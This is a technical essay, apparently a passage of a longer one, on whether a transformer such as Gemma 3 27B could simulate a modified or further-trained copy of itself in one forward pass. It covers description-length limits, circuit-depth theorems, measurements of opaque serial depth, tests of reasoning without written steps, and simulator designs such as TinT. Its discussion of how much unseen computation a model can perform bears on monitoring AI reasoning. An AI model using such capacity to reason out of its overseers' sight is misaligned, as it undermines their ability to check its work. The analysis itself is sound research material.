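A network that takes all its weights as ordinary inputs has a related problem. To receive its own six weights, the small network would need six inputs besides its usual two. Connecting each of them to units A and B would add 12 weights, which would need inputs too. Some weights would always lack inputs, because every new input adds at least one new weight. In *Challenge*, Larsen and Kwa (2023) invite readers to construct a network that steers its own training and must read its own weights. They note that this is possible only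 if the network uses some weights in more than one place. Transformers do this, since they apply the same weights at every position. Gemma would still need the lists of about five million tokens to take in all its weights at once. One commenter suggests that a real network would at best pick up clues about its weights, perhaps as a short summary of how it behaves on various inputs.

### How long a description has to be

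No code can save much space if the changes to the network can be arbitrary. Suppose each of the small network's six weights can take 16 values, and so needs 4 bits. There are then 16⁶, or 16,777,216, possible networks, and 24 bits are just enough to give each its own description. With 23 bits there are only 8,388,608 descriptions, so at least half of the networks can't have their own. If two networks share a description, any prediction based only on that description must be the same for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them wherever their outputs differ.

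The same count applies to any number of weights. If N weights take b bits each, an arbitrary setting needs a description of Nb bits, or about 432 billion bits for Gemma. A code can describe some settings in fewer bits, but only about one setting in a million can have a description 20 bits shorter than Nb. Describing the change instead of the new weights doesn't help, because there are as many possible changes as possible results.

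Some different settings compute the same function, which shortens the description slightly. For example, swapping units A and B together with all their weights leaves every output unchanged. The 21,504 units in each of Gemma's layers can be reordered in the same way, and a code that ignored their order would save about 17 million bits across all layers, or 0.004 per cent of the total.

A language model's input sets a tighter limit than its activations. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so each token of a prompt can convey at most 18 bits. A full context conveys at most 2.4 million bits, enough to specify about 147,000 of the model's 27 billion weights. The cache may contain billions of numbers, but the model computes them all from the prompt using its fixed weights, so they can't add information about a change to the weights that the prompt leaves out. Panigrahi and colleagues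 avoid this limit by feeding numbers straight into the network as activations, which a user typing a prompt can't do.

This counting argument proves that no network can receive a description of an arbitrary modified copy in much less space than the weights take up. But it applies to a network that must tell all copies apart, and answering a question about one property of behaviour may need only a bit or two of information about the copy. The changes people make in practice are also far from arbitrary.

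### Changes with short descriptions

Training provides an example. When the small network took its first training step, A's input weights changed by −0.06 and −0.03, and B's by 0.04 and 0.02. A's changes are −0.03 times the input (2, 1), and B's are 0.02 times it. The column (−0.03, 0.02) and the row (2, 1) are therefore enough to reconstruct all four changes, because each is a number from the column times a number from the row. A matrix of changes that can be built this way has rank 1. A sum of r such matrices has rank at most r, and it is called low-rank if r is small compared with the size of the matrix.

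Writing the change as a column and a row saves nothing for a two-by-two matrix, since they contain four numbers between them, but it saves a lot for a big one. One of Gemma's matrices is 5,376 × 21,504 and has 115.6 million weights. A rank-1 change to it takes only 5,376 + 21,504 = 26,880 numbers. Rank-1 changes to every matrix in every layer take about 7.1 million numbers, which would fit in the lists of 1,320 tokens. Rank-16 changes take 114 million, about a sixth of what a full context can hold at one layer.

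Low-rank changes also take few operations to apply. For the input (2, 1), the row times the input is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and the column times 5 is (−0.15, 0.10). Adding these to the old sums of A and B, 2 and 1, gives new sums of 1.85 and 1.10. The calculation uses the old weights as they are, so a network simulating such a copy wouldn't need a second set of weights among its activations. It would still have to store the copy's activations separately from its own, because once one layer's output differs, every later layer receives a different input.

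In plain gradient descent, a step computed from one token changes each matrix by rank 1, and a step computed from 16 tokens changes it by at most rank 16. For one of the large matrices, describing the change by its low-rank factors stops saving space at around rank 4,300, so a step on a long document may take as much space to describe as an arbitrary change. The rank limit also doesn't hold for training methods that rescale the step for each weight separately.

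Text in the prompt can have the same effect as a low-rank change to the weights. *Learning without training* (2025) compares what a layer computes for a question with and without preceding context. Suppose a weight matrix receives the list v without the context, and the context would shift the matrix's output by δ. Adding the product of the column δ and the row v, divided by the sum of the squares of v's entries, to the matrix produces exactly the same shift without the context. It is the smallest rank-1 change that does this. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to layers like Gemma's, where the context has the same effect as rank-1 changes to two matrices plus a change to one list of numbers.

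A network can therefore compute the output of some modified copies by reading the right text. However, both results give the weight change that matches a given context. They don't provide a context that matches a given weight change, and there may not be one. The matching change also varies with the question, whereas a modified copy has the same weights for every question.

### What a simulated training run needs

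To simulate its own further training, a network needs the training data as well as a description of its present weights. A million tokens at 18 bits each come to 18 million bits, far less than the 432 billion bits of the weights, but they would fill Gemma's context window almost eight times over. The full 14 trillion tokens would take about 580 times as many bits as the finished weights, so giving the network those weights directly would take less space than giving it the data.

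The data must include the correct answers. In ordinary language training, the correct answer at each position is the next token, but a position cannot attend to later tokens. Panigrahi and colleagues solve this by letting positions in the training text attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In Gemma's training, the answers included a larger model's probabilities for 256 sampled tokens at every position, so a simulation of that run would need these too. Later training rewarded Gemma's own answers to problems. Those answers were part of its training data, so a simulation would also have to generate them, including the random choices that went into them.

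The order of the training data affects the final weights. For example, training a network with a single weight of 1 on the input 1, with a step size of 0.5, moves the weight to 0.5 and then to 1.25 if the correct output is first 0 and then 2. In the opposite order, the weight moves to 1.5 and then to 0.75. Describing the order of a thousand examples takes only about 8,500 bits, but the network can't work it out from the examples themselves. The same is true of the step size, which usually varies during a run, and of how the trainers group examples into batches.

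Most training methods also keep records between steps, known as the optimiser state. Adam, the method Kaplan and colleagues normally used, stores two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. For a model of Gemma's size, the weights and averages total 81 billion numbers. Kaplan and colleagues ran short of memory with their largest models, so they switched to a method that uses less. When training resumes with saved averages, two runs with identical weights and data can still end differently if their saved averages differ. A network would then need those averages as well as its own weights to predict the next step. A new run that starts its averages at zero avoids this problem, but a simulation would still have to store them as they build up.

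The backward half of each training step uses activations from the forward half, so they must be saved or recomputed. How To Scale Your Model counts roughly 20 lists of numbers per token and layer, which for Gemma comes to 6.7 million numbers per token. A full-context pass has enough operations to train on 43,700 tokens, but saving the activations for that many tokens at once would take about 290 billion numbers, more than ten times the number of weights. Trainers can reduce this by using smaller batches, or by discarding activations and recomputing them when needed. Recomputing all of them raises the number of operations from 6N to about 8N per token, so a full-context pass would have enough operations to train on about 33,000 tokens.

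## Counting steps that must happen in order

A long forward pass of Gemma 3 27B has enough operations to train on tens of thousands of tokens, but it cannot perform them in just any order. Each layer depends on the previous layer's activations, and each training step depends on the weights from the previous step, so spare operations are useful only where they can run in parallel.

In the small network, all four multiplications in the middle layer can happen at once. A and B then do their additions and replace negative sums with zero. Finally, the output unit does its two multiplications, then its addition. The network performs nine FLOP, but the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before has only five steps. The length of this chain is the network's serial depth.

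Making a layer wider adds little depth, because the terms of a long sum can be added in pairs, in parallel. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, and adding 5,376 takes 13. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a network with one input, two middle layers of four units each and one output. Its layers contribute 2, 4 and 3 steps, so its depth is 9, although it performs 39 FLOP.

### Circuits of constant depth

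Most theorems about depth concern circuits that work on bits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a circuit as a set of gates joined by wires that never loop back. A NOT gate flips one bit, while AND, OR and majority gates take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

Suppose a circuit must compute whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s. It could keep a running answer and flip it at every 1, which takes one step per bit. A shallower circuit tests in parallel whether there is at least one 1, whether there are at least two, and whether there are three. Majority gates can perform these tests if the designer adds some constant inputs. A NOT gate reverses the second result, and a final majority gate combines the three. For the bits 1, 0, 1, the results are yes, yes and no. Reversing the second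 gives yes, no and no, so the majority is no and the number of 1s is even. For a thousand bits, the circuit runs a thousand tests and reverses every second result, but its depth stays the same.

A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits like this can solve it at constant depth, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of the input length. AC0 is defined the same way but without majority gates, and it does not contain the odd-or-even problem. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states that AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0 and that TC0 lies within NC1. NC1 circuits use gates with at most two inputs, and their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Nobody has proved that NC1 contains a problem outside TC0.

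William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass of a transformer lies within TC0 if the number of layers does not grow with the prompt and each number has only about as many bits as the logarithm of the prompt's length. A transformer layer consists of multiplications, long sums, exponentials and divisions, and threshold circuits of constant depth can do each of these for numbers with so few bits. Each transformer layer therefore needs a fixed number of circuit layers, and 62 transformer layers need 62 times as many, however long the prompt is. With unlimited precision, a single activation could hold the entire prompt, and the proof would fail.

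*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) turns this upper limit into an exact description for transformers that receive extra filler symbols with the prompt. If precision grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If precision stays constant, the class shrinks to AC0. Making the network wider changes neither result, provided each position has enough bits to tell the positions apart. Increasing precision beyond the logarithm doesn't change them either. Repeating a block of layers more often as the prompt grows does lead to larger classes.

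So the padding discussed in the last section, which gives a simulation more positions to work in, adds parallel work but no depth. The split between AC0 and TC0 is harder to apply to a real model. Gemma's activations have 16 bits, and the base-2 logarithm of its full context length is 17. Either idealization fits, because both describe prompts that grow without limit, while Gemma's prompts have a maximum length.

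### Why TC0 does not settle the question

The TC0 limit does not rule out a network simulating a modified copy of itself, although Zhang and colleagues listed it among the reasons why today's language models fall short of full self-modelling. TC0 contains circuits of every constant depth, whether 10 or 10 million. A copy of Gemma has 62 layers, so running it is a TC0 task, even if the copy's weights are part of the input.

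*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a lemma that any procedure that runs a fixed transformer a constant number of times is still a shallow circuit in the TC0 sense. Running the original once and its copy a thousand times would therefore stay within TC0. So would a thousand training steps, if the number were fixed in advance. The limit matters only when the number of steps grows with the input, and even then a proof would have to show that no shallower method gives the same result.

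Such proofs are hard to find. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) explains why TC0 helps so little. A threshold circuit needs about n² wires to simulate even one attention layer on a prompt of n tokens. The best known lower bounds for constant-depth threshold circuits are only slightly above n wires, so they don't rule out anything a transformer might do. Proving stronger bounds would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

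### One layer too few

The argument needs a proof that L layers cannot compute everything that slightly more than L layers can. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single attention layer cannot reliably apply one large function to the result of another. Its limit for deeper networks depends on an unproved assumption about memory. Chen, Peng and Wu were the first to prove a limit for several layers without such an assumption.

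The task uses L lookup tables, a starting number and a list of keys. The first table turns the starting number, say 3, into another, say 7. The second table turns 7 and the first key into a third number, and so on to the last table. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order and the keys at the end. Because attention never reaches later text, the keys are not available at the positions that hold the tables, so the later lookups cannot be computed there in advance. The final position has to make the lookups one after another.

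A network with L + 1 layers can do this while remaining very small. According to Chen and colleagues, a network with L layers gets the wrong answer for some tables if the number of attention heads, multiplied by the width of each head and the number of bits in each activation, is at most the 16^L-th root of the prompt's length.

The proof models the network as a conversation between players. Each player holds one table, and each layer is a round in which players receive messages of limited length from players earlier in the text. A player who answers a question from later in the text does not remember the question. Chen and colleagues show, round by round, that a large set of possible tables always leads to the same messages. At the end, the last player cannot distinguish between two tables that require different answers, so it must be wrong about one of them.

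Between rounds, a player may compute anything at all from what it has received. The theorem therefore holds for any design of the blocks that work on one position at a time, but it puts no limit on the work done inside a position. It also depends on the order of the text. If every position could attend to later text as well, a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of L would be enough. (Writing out intermediate results avoids the limit too.)

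This theorem proves the original argument right in one case. A modified copy with L layers can solve the task with L − 1 tables. Suppose the original network, which also has L layers, must look up the copy's answer in one more table. That is the task with L tables, so a small enough original must sometimes fail. The theorem sets no such limit on computing the copy's answer alone, because the copy itself does this with L layers.

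The theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that the minimum length for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, is a number of tokens with more than 10³⁴ digits. By the same formula, even a single layer of that width would need about 10⁷⁶ tokens. The real threshold may be far lower, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem establishes a limit in principle without ruling anything out for prompts that anyone could supply.

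Results for related designs suggest that the principle is general. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the proof to networks that mix ordinary (full) attention with linear attention, which takes less computation. Adding up to 2^(3L²) linear-attention layers after each full one does not make up for one missing layer of full attention. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) concerns state-space models, which read text using a fixed-size memory. With L layers, they cannot apply L + 3 functions in a row unless the square of the width times the precision grows at least in proportion to N/L³, where N measures the size of the functions. That threshold is much closer to practical sizes than a 16^L-th root.

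*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) compares fixed-precision transformers with programs in C-RASP, a simple formal language, and proves that adding depth always makes some new problem solvable. In its experiments, the theory closely predicted how many layers trained transformers needed for problems with particular sequential dependencies. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) reports that, for one kind of search through a network of N linked points, the required size grows with N² for a single layer but only slightly faster than N for two layers.

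### When steps can be combined

A task that sounds sequential may need few layers. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task in which a network follows a chain of k links through a text. The network doesn't need a separate layer for each link, because all positions can follow links at the same time. In the first layer, every position finds the end of its own link. In the next, each position looks up the link found by the position it reached, and so moves two links along. The distance doubles with each further layer, to four links and then eight. The paper proves that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of k is enough. Its proof that fewer would not be enough assumes a widely accepted conjecture about parallel computing. Transformers trained on the task needed about the predicted depth and learned a similar method.

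Doubling works because every link is known in advance and two links combine into one that is just as easy to store. The layers of a modified copy are also known in advance if the network has the copy's weights, but they may not combine this way. In the small network, if a and b are the two inputs and neither unit's sum is negative, the output is 3(0.5a + b) − 2(a − b), which simplifies to −0.5a + 5b. This one-layer formula gives the correct output, 4, for (2, 1). For (1, 2) it gives 9.5, but the network outputs 7.5, because B's sum is −1 and so B outputs zero.

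A simulator could merge the layers of a small network by preparing a formula for each combination of active and inactive units. This obvious method fails for a layer with thousands of units, which has far too many combinations. Other methods might still work, and a particular copy may have regularities that make its layers easy to combine.

### How deep is a real network?

Counting layers is a crude way to measure depth, since designs differ in what goes into a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count simple operations instead, each on at most two numbers. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations between points that a person can interpret, such as the tokens of a written answer. For a language model that writes ordinary text, this is the depth of one forward pass. At full context length, they give these figures for the Gemma 3 family:

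| Model | Depth calculated by hand | Depth from their program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

All of these are upper bounds. The definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and nobody knows how to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of one circuit that works, and the true minimum could be much smaller. Their program gives higher figures because it doesn't make some simplifications, such as including a constant in a sum instead of adding it afterwards.

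Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, found a circuit of depth 1,954 for the 1B model, less than half of 4,490. Part of the difference comes from a looser definition of a step, since Redwood counts any operation on two 32-bit values as one. The rest comes from packing two activations into one value and doing some calculations in parallel. Redwood roughly estimates the depth of an ordinary transformer as the number of layers times (4 log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17), with each logarithm rounded up. This gives about 5,300 for the 27B model.

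If a task provably needs more than 11,662 steps in order, Gemma 3 27B cannot do it in one pass. But running a copy of Gemma also takes at most 11,662 steps, and perhaps far fewer, so we can't use this limit to determine how much depth the original would have to spare when simulating a modified copy. Proving that it would have none requires a lower bound on the steps the copy needs, and no one has established such a bound.

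Longer prompts hardly change the depth. For the 27B model, depth is 11,322 steps plus 20 times the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 adds 140 steps. Larger models are not much deeper either. Redwood Research finds that depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights active per token, and that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps. Developers of closed models publish less, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

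Depth also doesn't measure useful work. About 12,200 steps of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth come from a repeated normalization that handles only 16 numbers at a time and uses no learned weights. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in its measure. A simulation could hardly use these steps to run a copy's layers.

### The serial cost of training

Simulating a training run takes many more sequential steps than simulating a finished copy. The forward and backward halves of a training step each require about as many sequential steps as a forward pass, and each training step must finish before the next can begin. Simulated this way, S training steps and one run of the trained network take about 2S + 1 times the depth of a forward pass.

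For a single training step, the total is three forward depths, equivalent to 186 layers for Gemma, which has 62. For a thousand steps, it is 2,001 forward depths, or about 124,000 layers. The depth depends much more on the number of steps than on the amount of data. Trainers can process a million tokens in parallel as one batch, because the examples do not depend on one another and adding up a million gradients takes only 20 rounds. Splitting the same tokens into a thousand batches takes the same number of operations but several hundred times the depth.

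Some training runs have a parallel shortcut. Take again the network with one weight, w, which trains on the input 1 with a step size of 0.5. If the correct output is 0, a training step replaces w by 0.5w. If it is 2, the step replaces w by 0.5w + 1. Doing the first and then the second turns w into 0.25w + 1, which takes the starting weight of 1 to 1.25, the same result as before. The combined rule has the same form as each single step, and it does not require the starting weight. So a simulator can combine a thousand steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and finish in ten rounds. (The proof about state-space models uses the same kind of compression to summarize how a block of text changes a model's memory.)

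Adding a second layer makes this impractical. Suppose the network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another. The gradient for each weight is then the error times the other weight times the input, and the error itself contains the product of both weights. A training step therefore involves products of three weights, two steps involve products of up to nine, and ten steps up to 59,049. A combined rule still exists, but it soon becomes longer than the calculation it would replace.

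A general shortcut is unlikely because training can carry out such a wide range of computations. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent on suitable networks can emulate any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A method that could compress every such training run into a few parallel rounds could therefore do the same for every polynomial-time computation. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, though no one has proved it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in an environment where actions have uncertain results as a computation that probably can't be compressed this way.

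Abbe and Sandon's result concerns the worst case. Their networks start from weights chosen to make training carry out a particular algorithm, whereas ordinary training starts from random weights or an existing model. The theorem makes it unreasonable to expect one shortcut that works for every training run, but an ordinary run may well have regularities that allow a shortcut to its result, or to some property of it.

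A model that actually trains while it answers has more depth to use. Redwood Research counts each weight update towards a model's depth, because the changed weights can carry information from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. A network with fixed weights can't pass information this way, so it must fit any simulated training into the layers of a single pass.

### What trained models manage without writing

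Depth limits what a network could compute in one pass, even with the best possible weights. We need experiments to measure how much sequential work trained models actually do in that pass.

He and colleagues used a task with a known theoretical limit. The input is a list of rearrangements of five objects, each taken from a set of 60, and the answer is the rearrangement that results from applying them all in order. On long lists, a shallow circuit should do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. This prediction assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1, and it relies on David Barrington's proof in the 1980s that every problem in NC1 reduces to combining lists of this kind.

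The researchers trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after each item answered correctly at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. Models that had to answer at once did well on short lists but failed on longer ones. They could follow a list only up to a certain point, and models with more layers got further. This is good evidence that the number of layers set the limit here, since these models were trained to answer without writing.

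The evidence from large models is less direct. He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on competition math problems from MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. But these models had learned to solve problems in writing, so the drop may have come more from losing that writing than from having too few layers.

Kurtulush compared two ways of prompting the same models, with 800 problems from each of four benchmarks and 164 programming problems from a fifth. In one condition the model reasoned in up to 2,048 tokens, and in the other it had to answer directly, within 32 tokens for most tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, the results were:

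| Model | Layers | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 39.9% | 93.8% |

Direct answers became less accurate as problems required more steps, while accuracy with written reasoning stayed roughly level. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, written reasoning raised accuracy by at most 4.6 points. The programming results fit this pattern less well. Written reasoning raised the largest model's score by 23 points but lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's by 29.

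Kurtulush acknowledges that the direct condition is not strictly a test of one pass, because an answer of several tokens takes several forward passes. The GSM8K results also cannot show that the models ran out of layers. The 32B model failed on most of the problems even though eight steps of school arithmetic should fit easily into 64 layers, so it had evidently not learned to use its depth for them.

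The models in that comparison date from 2024, and later ones do better. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested whether models could combine facts they already knew without writing out the intermediate steps. A two-step question might ask for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions, compared with about 10 and 4 per cent for GPT-4. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

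Adding meaningless filler tokens after the question, or repeating the question, considerably improved the results of the strongest models. Filler adds positions that the model processes in parallel, but it adds no layers, so at least some of the earlier failures had a cause other than insufficient depth. Redwood Research also notes that there is no standard method for getting a model to do its best without writing out its reasoning. A plain prompt may understate what the model can do, while training it on similar questions may teach it an ability it did not have. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the most a forward pass could achieve, but they give some indication of how present models would do if asked about a copy. One factual lookup may use several layers, and running a copy of Gemma would mean computing 62 layers correctly in sequence, each with thousands of activations.

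## Networks built to run other networks

A trained model may fail to simulate a copy of itself only because it never learned how. Choosing the weights by hand avoids this problem, and several researchers have designed networks that run other networks. Their designs show how much larger a simulator has to be than the network it simulates, at least with the methods known so far.

For the small network from the first section, the simulator needs no extra computation. It takes eight inputs, two for the usual numbers and six for the weights. Where the network multiplies its first input by a fixed weight of 0.5, the simulator multiplies that input by the input holding the weight. It can then run every network of this shape in the same nine operations and five steps. But the simulator is not itself a network of this shape, because it has six more inputs and multiplies inputs by each other. To run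 other networks, an ordinary network therefore needs room for their weights and a way to multiply one activation by another.

### Universal circuits

A universal circuit takes a description of another circuit and an input for it, and produces the output that circuit would give. In 1976 Leslie Valiant constructed one that can simulate any circuit with n gates of at most two inputs each. Its size is proportional to n log n. For a billion gates the base-2 logarithm is about 30, so the universal circuit is larger by a constant multiple of 30. Most of its gates are switches that carry the result of each simulated gate to the gates that use it. No design can be much smaller, because specifying which gates feed which takes about log n bits per gate, and the universal circuit needs an input for every bit of the description.

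A modified copy has the same connections as the original, so a simulator for it needs no switches, as the eight-input example shows. Valiant's overhead comes from supporting circuits with arbitrary wiring.

Valiant's circuit can be far deeper than the circuit it runs. In 1985 Stephen Cook and James Hoover constructed a universal circuit whose depth is only a constant times the depth of its targets. The designer has to fix the maximum number of gates, c, and the maximum depth, d, in advance, and d must be at least about log c. (With two-input gates, a circuit of depth d can use at most 2^d inputs, so a much shallower universal circuit could not use the whole description of its target.) Keeping the depth this low requires a great many gates, with the total growing as c³d/log c. For targets with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ gates, ignoring the constant factor.

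Constant factors matter here, though theorists usually ignore them, because a network with 62 layers cannot run a copy of itself in one pass if the simulation takes 63 layers. Cook and Hoover's theorem shows that a simulator needs only moderate extra depth, but it doesn't show that a simulator can work without any.

### A transformer that trains a smaller transformer

The design by Panigrahi and colleagues, called Transformer in Transformer or TinT, trains and reruns a smaller model in four steps, all within one forward pass:

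1. TinT runs the inner model on some training text and measures its error.
2. It works backwards through the inner model to estimate the gradient.
3. It subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the inner model's weights.
4. It runs the inner model again with the new weights, on new text, and outputs the resulting predictions.

The last step is the simulation of a modified copy, although the copy is of the inner model and not of TinT.

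TinT holds the inner model's weights in extra positions before the text, as lists called prefix embeddings. Each layer has prefix embeddings containing the weights it needs, and attention multiplies those weights by the inputs. To determine how much one position should draw on another, attention multiplies two lists of activations entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose two prefix positions hold the input weights of units A and B from the small network, (0.5, 1) and (1, −1), and a text position holds the input (2, 1). Comparing the text position with A's weights gives 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and comparing it with B's gives 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1, which are the sums that A and B compute. The rest of the layer moves these results into the text position's list.

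This use of attention leaves out the usual rescaling that makes each position's scores add up to 1. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that ordinary attention can closely imitate this simplified kind, using twice as many heads (the parts of an attention layer that work in parallel), lists twice as long and one extra token.

TinT's main test case is OPT-125M, an open language model with 125 million weights in 12 layers. OPT-125M represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. TinT's lists are four times as long, so a single prefix position can hold four rows of a matrix, and 192 positions can hold all 768. Twelve attention heads share the multiplication, each taking one of the four rows and a third of its entries. An earlier approach copied weights to the text's position and multiplied them there. A simulator built that way would need at least 6.4 million weights just to multiply two lists of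 768 numbers, compared with 1.7 million using attention, and would have trillions of weights in total.

Panigrahi and colleagues give these sizes for TinT, in billions of weights:

| Inner model | Forward pass only | Forward pass, backward pass and update |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| OPT-350M | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 7.4 | 21.8 |

Separate layers for the second forward pass would bring the simulator for OPT-125M to about 1.6 billion weights, still under the two billion the paper reports.

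A simulator must be about three times as large as a model to run it this way, and eight to ten times as large to train it. At the training ratio, a network of Gemma's size could train an inner model with about three billion weights. TinT also has to be deeper than the inner model because it runs the inner model's passes one after the other, and each further training step adds more layers.

#### What TinT leaves out

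These sizes are possible only because TinT approximates the gradient. Panigrahi and colleagues expect that an exact version would be orders of magnitude larger.

One of TinT's approximations is for the gradient of normalization, the step that rescales a token's list of numbers to have an average of zero and a standard spread. Computing this gradient exactly takes many extra weights because it involves multiplying activations together at every position. TinT instead estimates it the way one estimates a slope from two nearby points. It multiplies the incoming gradient by a small number, adds it to the list, and normalizes the result. It then subtracts the original normalized list and divides by the same small number.

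TinT also treats the inner model's attention scores as constants when it backpropagates, so the gradient ignores how a change in one layer would shift attention in later ones. In the attention layers it updates only the value matrices, which determine what information a position passes on, and leaves the matrices that determine where attention goes unchanged. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that ignoring the scores makes little difference when each position attends almost entirely to one other token, but their theorem doesn't guarantee this when attention spreads over many tokens.

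The training is very short. To limit the simulator's depth, the researchers set a fixed budget, enough for one training step on all 12 layers or, for example, four steps on the top three.

#### How well it worked

The researchers first evaluated TinT on Wikipedia articles, training on the beginning of each article and testing on the rest. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 30 per cent of each article used for training, OPT-125M scored 29.6 without training and 29.3 inside TinT. Ordinary training with exact gradients brought it to 29.0. With 90 per cent used for training, both methods lowered perplexity from 28.0 to 27.4.

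They also used seven classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Calibration means dividing the probability of each answer by the probability the model gives that answer before seeing the text.

| | No examples | 32 examples | 32 examples, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 68.6 | 50.5 | 62.2 |
| OPT-125M inside TinT | 72.0 | 76.4 | 74.3 |
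| OPT-125M with ordinary training | 73.2 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 57.5 | 75.3 | 80.2 |

The gain of 26 points in the middle column is less impressive than it looks. Six of the tasks have two possible answers, and OPT-125M without training scored between 50 and 59 per cent on them, barely better than guessing. Calibration makes the untrained model more competent and reduces the gain to 12 points. (The paper's own summary puts the gain at 12 to 16 points, which fits only the calibrated results.)

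TinT's scores are closer to those of ordinary training on average than on individual tasks. With no examples, it scored 78.5 per cent on Amazon reviews, compared with 85.5 for ordinary training, but 76 per cent on one set of film reviews, compared with 70. TinT therefore gets the benefit of a training step without reproducing the model that ordinary training would produce, so its answer to a particular question would sometimes differ from that model's.

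### Running any transformer at the same depth

TinT has more layers than the model it runs. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) avoid the extra layers in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, where they prove that one transformer with fixed weights can exactly reproduce the output of any transformer with the same number of layers and heads. The description of the transformer being reproduced goes into the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. But these lists have to be much longer than that transformer's own.

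Their main proof is for transformers made only of attention layers. Consider one with two layers of two heads each, in which each token is a single number, x. Each head averages the numbers from several positions, in proportions set by its attention scores, and multiplies the result by a weight. Suppose the weights are 2 and 3 in the first layer and 5 and 7 in the second. A number can take four routes through the heads, and the products of the weights along them are 10, 14, 15 and 21. The output is the sum of the results from the four routes.

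The universal transformer starts with these products already in place. Its embedding turns x into the list (10x, 14x, 15x, 21x). In the first layer, head 1 keeps the first two entries and sets the others to zero, while head 2 keeps the last two. In the second layer, head 1 keeps the first and third entries, and head 2 keeps the second and fourth. Passing the list through head 1 in the first layer and head 2 in the second leaves only 14x, which is correct because 2 × 7 = 14. A final step adds the entries. The heads multiply only by 0 or 1, whatever the target's weights are. The list needs further entries so that each head can compute the same attention scores as its counterpart in the target.

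One of the paper's experiments has the right size for a full calculation. The target has three layers, two heads per layer, tokens of 30 numbers and heads that compare lists of 28 numbers:

- Routes through all three layers: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, each with 30 entries, or 240 in total.
- Partial routes, on which the attention scores depend: 1 before the first layer, 2 before the second and 4 before the third, or 7 in total.
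- Entries for each partial route: two lists of 28 numbers for each of the two heads, or 112. For all seven, this makes 784.
- Width of the universal transformer: 240 + 784 = 1,024.

So each token needs a list 34 times as long as in the target. The embedding matrix has 30 × 1,024 = 30,720 entries, about 1.5 times the target's 20,160 weights.

A transformer with L layers of H heads has H^L routes, and the width grows at the same rate. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives about 9 trillion routes. With GPT-2's list sizes, the formula gives a width of about 8 quadrillion numbers per token, compared with 768 in GPT-2. The growth comes entirely from having several heads per layer. With one head per layer there is only one route, and a similar construction for GPT-2's 12 layers and list sizes needs 2,304 numbers per token.

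#### Why the width has to grow

Liu and colleagues also prove that any simulator of this type needs a width of at least H^(L/2). For 12 heads and 12 layers, this is 12⁶, or 2,985,984. The bound holds even if each of the target's tokens is a single number and the simulator is given the correct attention scores.

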